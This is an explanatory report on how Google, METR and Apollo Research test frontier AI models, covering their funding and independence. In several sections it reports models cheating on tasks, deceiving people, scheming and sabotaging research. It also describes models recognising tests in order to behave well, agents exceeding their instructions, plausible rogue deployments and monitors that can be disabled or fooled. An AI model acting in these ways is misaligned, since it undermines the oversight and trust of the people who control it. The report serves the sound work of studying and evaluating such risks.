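Google's safety reports identify testers by the subject they worked on and name almost none of them. The Gemini 3 Pro report refers to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell whether one group or several worked on each subject. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said he could not understand why Google withheld the names.

Google named some of its outside testers under political pressure. According to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in April 2025, did not mention outside testing. Google added a reference to external testers 12 days later. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust over delayed Gemini* (2025) reports that they complained the model card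 lacked substantive detail about external evaluations. A Google spokesperson then told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis (*60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*).

The spokesperson also said the UK AI Security Institute received the model only after its release. In a separate statement to TIME, the company had listed the institute's checks as part of its "development process", which many readers would take to mean testing before release.

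In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three groups as testers of Gemini 3 in a post about its partnership with the institute. The company did not say which group had tested what. The tests for scheming and sabotage in the Gemini reports closely resemble Apollo's usual work, so Apollo probably ran them. By comparison, Anthropic's public page *Voluntary commitments* names METR and the British and American government testers.

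### What Google gets from its testers

Outside groups found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted the finding but thought severe harm very unlikely, because the model was poor at acting stealthily and at understanding its own situation. In another evaluation, the model was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research but did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. A test of extremism and threats to democracy, using about 75,000 prompts, produced few overtly harmful responses.

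Google repeatedly describes the outside results as consistent with its own. Agreement between independent tests is useful evidence, but Google chose the testers, and its reports summarize their findings without including the testers' full reports. Outside tests seem most valuable where Google has no test of its own. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had no test for radicalization or harm to democracy, and it passed the outside findings on both to the teams responsible for monitoring and safeguards.

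Google also buys the kind of work that Anthropic advertised for. An unnamed third party helped it develop 50 capture-the-flag challenges, 12 of them hard. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the hard ones and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google had expected the set to become too easy for its models, so it asked the same third party for more realistic challenges that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 new challenges from start to finish. Improvements in the models can therefore bring a test builder more work, at least while the developer remains satisfied with that builder.

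Google's disclosures had grown by October 2026, when it published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report has separate sections on independent external testing and on work with other third parties. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi) puts the report at 217 pages, but he complains that he often could not tell what the scores meant. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that Google planned to finish testing with US government agencies and a small pool of trusted partners before a wider release.

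Google's formal commitment to involving outsiders is still weak. Its safety framework, last updated in April 2026, involves them "where required or appropriate", according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that update, concludes that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

### What a founder could learn from each company

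Anthropic's call gave potential founders subjects, formats and standards to work from, and they could apply without contacts at the company. Because Anthropic advised them to begin with a handful of tasks, a first attempt took few resources. But founders could not tell how many grants Anthropic would make or how long the money would last. An offer to fund work is also weaker evidence of demand than a record of buying it.

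Google has that history, but outsiders see little of it. Without knowing the fees or the full list of testers, a founder cannot judge what to charge or which subjects Google's testers already cover. Google also says it chooses groups partly for their experience in evaluating models, which a new organization lacks unless its founders bring it. Google's private selection is therefore more likely to keep existing testers in business than to prompt someone to start a new organization.

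A newcomer could still get Google's attention by publishing a good test. Google's reports include results from METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and from SecureBio's virology test. Google could use both without hiring either group to examine Gemini. A grant from Anthropic or a charity could pay for such a test, and building it would give a new group some of the experience Google looks for.

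## METR: access without payment

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies but relies on them for early access to their models. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its history helps show how much developers can influence a tester they do not pay.

### Before GPT-4

METR began as ARC Evals, a project Beth Barnes ran inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*, Barnes (2022) advertised for 3 to 10 contractors at $50 an hour. She already had three or four contractors and interns studying how close language models were to being able to seek power successfully.

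The work resembled a text-based game. A model tried to earn money and copy itself, while a contractor supplied the world's responses. The team also looked for steps that a model would have to complete to gain power but could not, no matter how carefully it was prompted. For each step, they then tried to argue that the model could avoid it, or complete it with extra training or a helper program. If these arguments failed, the step was some evidence that current models were not yet dangerous.

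Barnes posted the advertisement on 19 July 2022. In August, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The project therefore had staff and a research question before OpenAI started looking for testers. The advertisement does not name the models the team used, so a developer may have given the team some access earlier. However, there is no sign that ARC started the project at a developer's request.

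OpenAI chose its experts for their research or experience, and acknowledged that this probably favoured risks already prominent in universities and AI companies. ARC already had people working on self-replication, which probably made it an obvious choice.

### The GPT-4 and Claude pilots

ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for autonomous replication, which it defined as a model's ability to keep running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

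The team connected the model to a program that repeatedly prompted it for its next action and let it run code, use a web browser and reason in text. The team then gave the model a task, such as installing the best available open-source language model on a server. They allowed actions that were safe and legal, and simulated the results of the others. When the model tried to email someone, for example, a researcher received the message and replied as that person. The team noted where the model got stuck and tested whether small changes to the prompts helped.

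The researchers thought it very unlikely that casual users could get these versions of GPT-4 or Claude close to replicating themselves without further training. But they found that better prompts and software made a large difference to what the models could do, and that a developer's ordinary training for other purposes could improve the abilities needed to replicate.

ARC's tests gave only limited reassurance about GPT-4 because they covered only early versions. The version OpenAI released could handle longer inputs and was better at some kinds of problem-solving, two areas where weaknesses had held the earlier versions back. ARC also could not retrain the model for the tasks. METR later quoted OpenAI's acknowledgement that ARC would need to retrain and test the final version before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

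Some people nevertheless thought that METR was an auditor. In a correction published after it left ARC, METR said that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described the work as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or as research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, so the team had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. There was no formal expectation that the results would affect release decisions, and the team did not have enough access for a proper evaluation.

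METR gave up a valuable credential by making this correction. It also said it might hire staff and raise money for formal outside evaluations, depending partly on whether developers wanted to work with it and would give it the necessary access. Its plans also depended on whether governments would require such access or prefer to test models themselves. METR's first priority was the science of evaluation, which it could pursue without becoming an auditor.

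### Leaving ARC

According to METR's *Updates*, ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and in December it became a separate nonprofit called METR. By then it had worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Developer access therefore came before METR was an independent organization, though probably after the project began.

The pilots may have helped the project attract the money to leave. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, recommended a $220,000 grant after examining the project's strategy and track record, which presumably included the pilots, according to Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals*. Longview said it recommended the grant because the project would find out whether models could do extremely dangerous things and, if so, call for strong guarantees. A donor with that policy aim might have supported the project without the pilots, but there would have been less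 evidence that developers would cooperate.

METR also helped create demand for its own kind of work. In September 2023 it published the basic components of responsible scaling policies such as Anthropic's. METR says it prototyped this approach and that many developers have since adopted policies built on it. So when developers asked for tests of their models' abilities, as Anthropic did in 2024, they did so partly because METR had encouraged them to make commitments that depended on the results.

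### The rules on money

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and takes no compensation for assessing their risks. It also cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to METR's *Why donate?*. An OpenAI engineer, for example, cannot give METR money or instruct a charitable fund to do so.

METR does accept free model use. Developers give it what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Several have also given it ongoing free access for research when no evaluation was under way.

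In an earlier appeal for funds, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and their donations totaled less than half of its funding. She listed these donations and free model access as examples of conflicting incentives. METR has since ruled out the donations but kept the free access.

The stricter rule may cost METR donations. Employees of frontier developers are often well paid, and some worry about the risks METR studies, so they would be natural donors. METR's wording of the rule for donors does not mention former employees or shareholders, and no rule about donations could cover personal ties. For example, Holden Karnofsky, who advised ARC Evals, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. METR also has a fuller conflict-of-interest policy and has committed to disclosing in its assessments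 any conflict it has not been able to mitigate.

Philanthropy has supplied most of METR's money. METR received its first large grant in October 2024, ten months after it became independent. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR would study whether models could act as autonomous agents, and RAND would focus on misuse.

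In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of around $71 million, more than four times its share of the Audacious money. In November 2025, it had told donors that each of its three main research programmes could use about $5 million in 2026. The commitments may cover several years, so they are not a measure of METR's annual budget. Even so, the fee a developer might pay for a single evaluation would add little to METR's funding.

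METR's other supporters include charitable foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. These funders may also influence what METR studies. The Audacious money, for instance, was for a particular programme on dangerous abilities.

### Competing with developers for staff

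Developers do not fund METR, but they raise its costs by recruiting from the same small pool of researchers. Barnes explained in her appeal that METR has to judge developers' arguments that their models are safe. These arguments increasingly depend on details of how a company trained the model and developed its safeguards. METR therefore needs people who understand current research at the frontier developers, and many of them could work there instead.

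Barnes called hiring excellent researchers and engineers the main constraint on METR's output. Fundraising limited hiring to some degree, especially because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. A donation-funded tester may therefore need more money when developers do well, even if its workload stays the same.

METR has had some success in this competition. In 2025 it hired Tom Cunningham, a senior economist who had most recently been a data scientist at OpenAI. METR now lists more than two dozen technical staff, compared with Barnes's three or four contractors and interns in 2022. People who have worked for developers know how those companies operate, but they may be reluctant to criticize former colleagues or may hope to go back. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would reduce this conflict of interest but make recruitment even harder.

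### From replication to time horizons

During 2024 METR moved from testing for replication towards measuring autonomous ability more generally. That year it published preliminary evaluations of GPT-4o and o1-preview, and compared AI agents with human experts at AI research. The broader measurements made progress easier to track, because a model can improve a great deal and still fail a replication test, and a series of failures gives little idea of how soon a model will pass.

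METR's main measure since 2025 has been the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a policy reason for developing it. Many frontier developers had promised to base their safeguards on specific AI abilities, so they needed tests to track and forecast those abilities.

To compute a time horizon, METR first finds out how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

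p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and p(t) is the model's estimated chance of completing it. The number k determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and k is 1. Its estimated chance of success is 80 percent on a task that takes a person 1 hour, and 20 percent on one that takes 16 hours. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore 1 hour. Someone who wanted to rely on the model without supervising it would probably care more about the 80 percent horizon, or an even stricter one.

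The conference organizer AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* notes that the measure describes how difficult a task is for people, not how long the model works without stopping. A model with a 4-hour horizon might finish a 4-hour task in ten minutes.

METR reported in March 2025 that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, a roughly thousandfold increase. Policymakers and forecasters could extend this trend into the future, which they could not do with a pass-or-fail result on replication.

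Much of this research did not need early access. METR can measure a model after its release, and it has tested models with public weights, such as Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Early access was also unnecessary for another of its best-known studies, a randomized trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. Free tokens would still have made the measurements cheaper.

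### What early access added for GPT-5.6 Sol

Early access lets METR publish its findings around the time of a release instead of starting work then. On 26 June 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated the model's 50 percent time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

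A hypothetical example shows how much the treatment of cheating matters. A model attempts ten tasks that each take a person about 20 hours. It completes two honestly, appears to complete four by cheating, and fails the other four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 20 percent. If the tester excludes the cheating runs, the rate is two out of six, or 33 percent. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60 percent. On these tasks alone, only the last method would put the 50 percent horizon above 20 hours.

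None of the methods is obviously right. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly if it had tried. Excluding the attempts where it cheated avoids assuming either success or failure, but it also removes many of the hardest tasks if the model cheats most on those. METR had already halved its estimate for GPT-5.4 after reviewers found similar shortcuts. For Sol, the choice of method changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

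The larger figures are also weak because they go well beyond the length of the available tasks, so they depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Most of the tasks behind METR's original calculations took people 8 hours or less, and by November 2025 METR was building longer ones because the best models could already complete many of the existing tasks. The evaluation is therefore better evidence of how Sol behaves in tests than of exactly how long a task it can complete. Evidence about its behavior was still useful at release, because a single figure from the developer could have hidden the cheating entirely.

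### Beyond testing before release

METR argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, because models could be dangerous before their public release. A developer's staff may use a powerful model internally long before customers do, and a thief could steal it during that time. A test in the last weeks before release comes too late to prevent harm from either.

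METR was criticizing a type of test that it ran itself and that developers were relatively willing to arrange, which is some evidence that it did not simply study whatever developers offered. However, later access influenced how it put the argument into practice. In 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI and assessed whether that model or its near successors posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR says this work inspired it to attempt risk assessment across the industry. It planned to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time.

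METR also began reviewing developers' own assessments. It advised on OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments and, in October 2025, published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Anthropic presented its argument and evidence, and METR examined whether they supported the conclusion. METR thought the pilot came much closer than earlier work to the rigorous and transparent scrutiny it wanted. But it had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and it said its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. METR also wanted outsiders to make their own assessments, since they might consider different threats.

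By November 2026 METR had published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports:

- in March, the report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6;
- in May, the part of the February 2026 report on risks from automated AI research;
- in October, the part of the August 2026 report on misalignment in high-stakes settings;
- in November, the part of the August report on automated AI research.

Repeated reviews let METR compare Anthropic's arguments from one report to the next. But Anthropic still writes the report under review, so it initially decides which risks and evidence to discuss. METR has also done its own work at the company, and says that in October 2026 it assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Its staff have also tested the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI.

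### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's most ambitious attempt to assess companies instead of single models is its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered the AI agents they used internally from 16 February to 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models and to their raw chains of thought. The companies also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided what non-public information of its own METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

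METR mainly asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. It divided this question into means, motive and opportunity.

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

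To assess motive, METR examined publicly reported incidents, incidents that companies had reported to it privately, and cheating in its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment or to tests designed to measure a model's tendency to misbehave.

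To assess opportunity, it considered how easily people could detect misbehaviour. The most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and an attacker could disable or fool them.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

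These conclusions needed fewer caveats than METR's earlier ones because it had seen much more. Its position had changed a great deal since GPT-4.

| | GPT-4 pilot | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Early versions of one model | Internal use of AI at four companies |
| Access | No final version and no retraining | Most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought and non-public company information |
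| Publication | No right to disclose findings outside the company | METR controlled the public report; each company approved disclosure of its own information |
| Use of the results | No formal expectation that they would affect release | A public judgment on the industry, with no power to require changes |

Any participating company could leave without public notice, for any reason, at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn. The four named participants stayed, but readers cannot tell whether another company joined and then left. If one did, the published findings might make the industry look safer than it was.

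### Good relations with the companies

Because METR refuses payment, a developer cannot put pressure on it by withholding a fee. A company that resents a report can still refuse METR early access to its next model, stop supplying tokens or decline to join another assessment.

The Frontier Risk Report contains direct evidence that this dependence matters. METR states that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and METR's judgments along the way. Partly for this reason, it offered the silent exit, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies on ability or safety. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

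Some of these concessions are more serious than others. Any careful researcher might leave out a claim with weak support. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss, because readers can't easily tell whether one company monitors its agents better than another. Redactions are harder to judge from outside. METR mentioned them only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any specific note.

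METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these pressures, and the report gives some reason to believe it. The companies had no right to approve the public text, although they saw a draft a week before publication and METR made minor changes in response. The published findings include deceptive agents and monitors that could fail, which developers would not be eager to publicize. METR also disclosed its concessions so that readers can take them into account. The influence it describes seems to have affected details and comparisons more than the overall verdict, but only METR and the companies have seen the material needed to confirm this.

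Confidentiality limits what METR's staff can say even when they have no report to negotiate. METR tells them not to comment on developers based on non-public information. They may discuss specific points, such as a published test result, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping judgments about what a company's models can do. Only researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's outputs, and they refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even among colleagues. These rules protect the companies' secrets, which is a reasonable condition of access, but they also prevent some of the best-informed outsiders from sharing their general impressions with the public.

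A paid tester with the same access would have to worry about losing fees as well as damaging its relationships with developers. METR's policy of not taking payment therefore protects it from one of these pressures, and the large donations it receives let it keep working on public models if a developer shuts it out. Companies have also had other reasons to give METR access, including its investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. But neither donations nor reputation obliges a developer to cooperate.

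METR wants future assessments to follow clearer standards for what companies disclose, both to the assessor and to the public. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The original four companies would find it harder to drop out unnoticed in a second round, because readers could compare the new list of participants with the first.

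## Apollo Research: from a grant-funded group to a company

Unlike METR, which refuses money from AI developers, Apollo Research asks them to pay market rates. Apollo, which looks for scheming in AI models, began in London in 2023 on charitable grants and became a company with private investors in January 2026. Its founders had considered such a change from the beginning. They had also explained how an auditor that depends on a few AI developers could go wrong.

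### The plan in 2023

*Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023) introduced a team of eight that would study strategic deception, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but hides different ones. Part of the team would build behavioural tests, which judge a model by what it does. The rest would work on interpretability, because the founders expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioural test. They hoped to combine the two approaches eventually, but thought interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the most capable models.

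Apollo planned to audit developers' models as an outside organization and wanted to start pilot projects with them as soon as possible. ARC Evals, the project that became METR, was already testing a wide range of abilities, including self-replication. Apollo's founders thought a second team would be useful even if it did the same work, but they chose to study deception in more depth. ARC Evals' pilots with GPT-4 and Claude had shown that developers would let outsiders test their models, which probably made auditing seem realistic for a new group.

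Some of the plan did not depend on developers. The team could publish its methods, show lawmakers what models could do and help draft rules for audits without seeing an unreleased model. The founders also promised that if Apollo got access and found its tools inadequate, they would make that widely known.

A reader asked whether Apollo would measure how well models could deceive or how inclined they were to do so. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive, replied that it would do both. Apollo would first look for the component skills of deception while giving the model a lot of help, then test for deception as a whole. It would repeat these tests with less and less help, and finally study which training methods make models more deceptive. Apollo's later research followed this order fairly closely, which is useful evidence about how much its customers changed its direction.

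The founders had not settled on a legal form. They were considering a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also binds it to a stated public purpose. Their choice would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether they could find a product that both made money and increased safety. They suggested audits, red-teaming and interpretability tools, but warned that maximizing profit from these would create "obvious perverse incentives". They would have preferred to rely entirely on philanthropic or public money. But in a funding application that summer, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo said it planned to become a public benefit corporation within a year so that it could grow faster and draw on more kinds of funding.

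In November 2023, Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* predicted that an auditor's main customers would be the few leading developers, giving the auditor an incentive to become "sycophantic" towards them. Apollo compared this to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. It thought the problem would largely disappear if regulators chose the auditors. If developers kept the choice, it expected them to favour cheap audits and safety to suffer.

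Apollo also thought the profits from selling audits could pay for research into better ones. But it admitted another bad incentive: an auditing company gains from more regulation whether or not the regulation is good. It considered this a small problem for the time being because there was so little regulation of AI.

### Grants before contracts

Apollo's early money came from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* lists a June 2023 grant of $1,535,480. Apollo had also received about $500,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from others. That was enough to pay the existing team for about a year.

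To hire three more researchers, Apollo asked for about $600,000 on Manifund, a platform where individual grantmakers discuss applications in public. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had mentored Hobbhahn, arranged with Tristan Hume, another grantmaker, to give a combined $300,000. Hubinger said Apollo's agenda was close to the one he would have written for a new organization. One of his main reservations was that a small group might struggle to get access to the most capable models, which would slow its work substantially.

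Apollo Research (2024) reported on its first anniversary, in May, that it had received money from seven philanthropic sources and won two commercial contracts. The UK AI Security Institute had hired it to build tests for deception. Apollo had also red-teamed OpenAI's fine-tuning API, which lets customers retrain a model on their own data, before its launch. Another developer had consulted Apollo on the part of its safety policy about deception.

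By the end of 2024 Apollo was also working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes income from governments and frontier developers alongside its grants. Apollo had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, and then hired five more. But its leaders complained in both updates about how much time they spent raising money. Some of the people Apollo wanted to hire or keep had gone to industry, where pay was much higher. It was still looking for philanthropists who would commit at least $1 million a year.

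Grants paid for Apollo's founding, before any money came from developers. The prospect of working with developers still mattered, because the plan that donors agreed to fund included auditing developers' models. Philanthropic funding continued after the contracts began. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — General Support* describes a later grant of $2,178,700, which was larger than the original one.

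Apollo Research published its rules on payment in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (November 2025). It argues that testers should charge for their work, as auditors do in established industries, at least until a better system exists. It accepts no work where payment depends on the result. Apart from evaluation contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of evaluations of that developer.

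The ban on investments goes further than OpenAI's promise that fees will not depend on results. For example, it would stop OpenAI from buying a stake in Apollo even if the shares had no connection to any test. However, the published rules do not limit how much of Apollo's income can come from one developer, the danger Apollo identified in 2023.

### From o1 to anti-scheming training

Apollo's best-known result came from testing both early-access and public models. It tested OpenAI's o1 before release, and on 5 December 2024 it published the paper *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, which gave more detail than OpenAI's system card. In-context scheming means scheming in pursuit of a goal that the model picked up from its instructions or surroundings rather than in training.

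TIME's report, excerpted in the blog post *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), named o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models that deceived people in contrived scenarios. Hobbhahn said that models from before 2024 had not shown this ability. He added that Apollo did not claim that the scenarios were realistic, or that models could cause a catastrophe with their current abilities. The study therefore belongs to the early stage of the sequence he described in 2023, when testers give a model a lot of help to find out what it can do.

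Apollo needed OpenAI's permission to test o1 before release, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already available to customers. Early access let Apollo publish its findings on o1 while the model was in the news. Apollo relied less on early access for its broader conclusion that models from more than one company could scheme.

The result also changed Apollo's plans. Apollo organizes its tests around safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It had proposed three arguments that a developer could make about scheming:

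- The model is incapable of scheming.
- The model can scheme, but it is incapable of causing serious harm that way.
- The developer's monitoring and other controls would prevent serious harm even if the model schemed competently.

After December 2024, Apollo thought that developers could no longer rely on the general argument that their models were unable to scheme. It recommended monitoring the chains of thought of the most capable models. It also planned to test whether a model could do serious harm inside an AI company, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in another model or steering a safety researcher's work. It intended to start work on controls around the second quarter of 2025. The monitoring product it later sold grew out of this research plan, which it had published a year before becoming a company.

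In 2025 Apollo warned Anthropic about an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo could test the snapshot only because it had early access, which customers did not have. A tester afraid of losing a customer might want to soften such a warning. The warning is therefore evidence against the idea that working with developers had made Apollo sycophantic, though one case cannot prove that it was always so frank.

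Apollo was a partner as well as a tester in its next large project with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, published on 17 September 2025, describes tests the two organizations developed together and an early method for reducing scheming. The organizations could not observe scheming directly, so they measured covert actions, such as withholding or distorting task-relevant information. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, they used dozens of scenarios and saw behaviour consistent with scheming in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

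The method was a form of deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. AiNews' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* reports that it reduced covert actions by a factor of up to 30. A reduction of that size would lower a rate of 12 percent of runs to 0.4 percent. All four models were on sale by September 2025, so Apollo could have run many of the tests as an ordinary customer. But only OpenAI could retrain its closed models, so no outsider could have done the second half of the study without a developer's help.

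Such a partnership gives a tester more to study but also makes it partly responsible for a method the developer may later use. If Apollo tested a future OpenAI model trained in this way, it would be assessing work it had helped with. Recusing staff with financial interests would not solve that problem, because Apollo itself would have an interest in the method's reputation.

### Short tests and models that notice them

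Apollo had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose. A tester can run ready-made scenarios in that time. It is much harder to read the transcripts, work out why a model behaved oddly and write new scenarios to check the explanation.

Apollo has adapted to short deadlines by making its tests more routine. In a December 2025 hiring post, it said it ran evaluation campaigns every couple of weeks on models from the major developers. This practice probably helps Apollo get more done in a short testing window, and staff who see many models can tell when one is unusual. Apollo also said in the post that it chooses its own research agenda and decides what to publish. However, under supplier terms like those OpenAI has disclosed, a tester needs the developer's written approval to publish.

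In March 2025 Apollo reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified alignment evaluations as tests, a behaviour called evaluation awareness. A model that does this may behave well only during the test, so a low rate of misbehaviour would be hard to interpret even if testers had more time.

A hypothetical model might misbehave in 1 percent of runs when it recognizes a test and in 10 percent when it does not. If it recognizes 60 percent of tests, the tester will see misbehaviour in 4.6 percent of runs (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10). If the next version recognizes 90 percent of tests but is otherwise the same, the tester will see misbehaviour in only 1.9 percent of runs (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10). The measured rate falls by more than half, although the model is just as likely as before to misbehave when it does not recognize a test.

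The same problem affects the anti-scheming study. Training a model to reason about rules may also make it better at recognizing tests, which could explain some of the reduction in covert actions. The researchers warned that situational awareness could distort their results.

By 2026, OpenAI's reports of Apollo's findings covered evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, as in its account of the GPT-5.5 tests. This information makes the test results more useful to readers, but it does not show how the model would behave if it did not suspect a test.

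Apollo responded by changing its priorities. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says its agenda has moved from scheming evaluations to a "Science of Scheming", with evaluations as the second priority. Apollo wants to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. Tests of current models cannot settle either question. Apollo had found that models seemed better aligned when reasoning about oversight, and worried that long training on difficult tasks would teach models to game their overseers.

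This is the last stage in the sequence Hobbhahn set out in 2023, when Apollo had no known contracts with developers. It suggests that developers had more influence over which models Apollo examined, and when, than over the questions it wanted to answer. In September 2026 Hobbhahn also told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse, according to a summary in Apollo Research's *Our blog*. The founders had promised to make such inadequacies public. His statement was poor publicity for the tests Apollo had been selling, but it supported the case for the deeper access Apollo wanted next.

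### What happened to interpretability

Apollo's founders had hoped interpretability would catch deception that behavioural tests missed. By the time evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, had made the need for this more obvious, Apollo no longer listed an interpretability team.

The work had started slowly. Apollo kept its interpretability research private for the first six months because it feared that publishing would help developers build more powerful models. It later said that the lack of outside feedback had done more harm than it expected. It also spent about nine months trying to build a new framework and a method to go with it. The method's results were mostly negative, and Apollo concluded that it had moved on to large models before it understood small ones well enough.

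Apollo was still pursuing interpretability in 2024. In April, its *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) called tests based on interpretability "a core part of Apollo's vision". By December, Apollo was trying to split a network's parameters, or weights, into the smallest set of simple parts that could explain what the network does. Early results on toy models encouraged the team. Apollo was also testing whether simpler methods could detect deception from a model's internal states. It thought these methods could add a layer of defence but were not reliable enough alone.

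Apollo said it wanted to do this outside the large companies because most interpretability research followed directions similar to theirs, and it wanted its own work to be less correlated with them. It was looking for a large funder to support this. In January 2025 its staff led *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review whose co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

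Lee Sharkey, the co-founder who led Apollo's interpretability team, later moved to Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpretability. MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, a profile by a training programme for AI safety researchers, says his team at Goodfire has worked on methods for decomposing parameters, the approach he had pursued at Apollo. Apollo's update of May 2026 lists research on scheming, monitoring and governance, but does not mention an interpretability team or explain the change.

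Several explanations fit these events. Apollo may not have found the large funder it wanted. Its known contracts were for tests and advice, so interpretability may have been harder to fund. Or Sharkey may have had a better offer, since interpretability could attract a lot of money elsewhere. Goodfire has raised $150 million from investors at a valuation of $1.25 billion. One of them, Juniper Ventures, also invested in Apollo.

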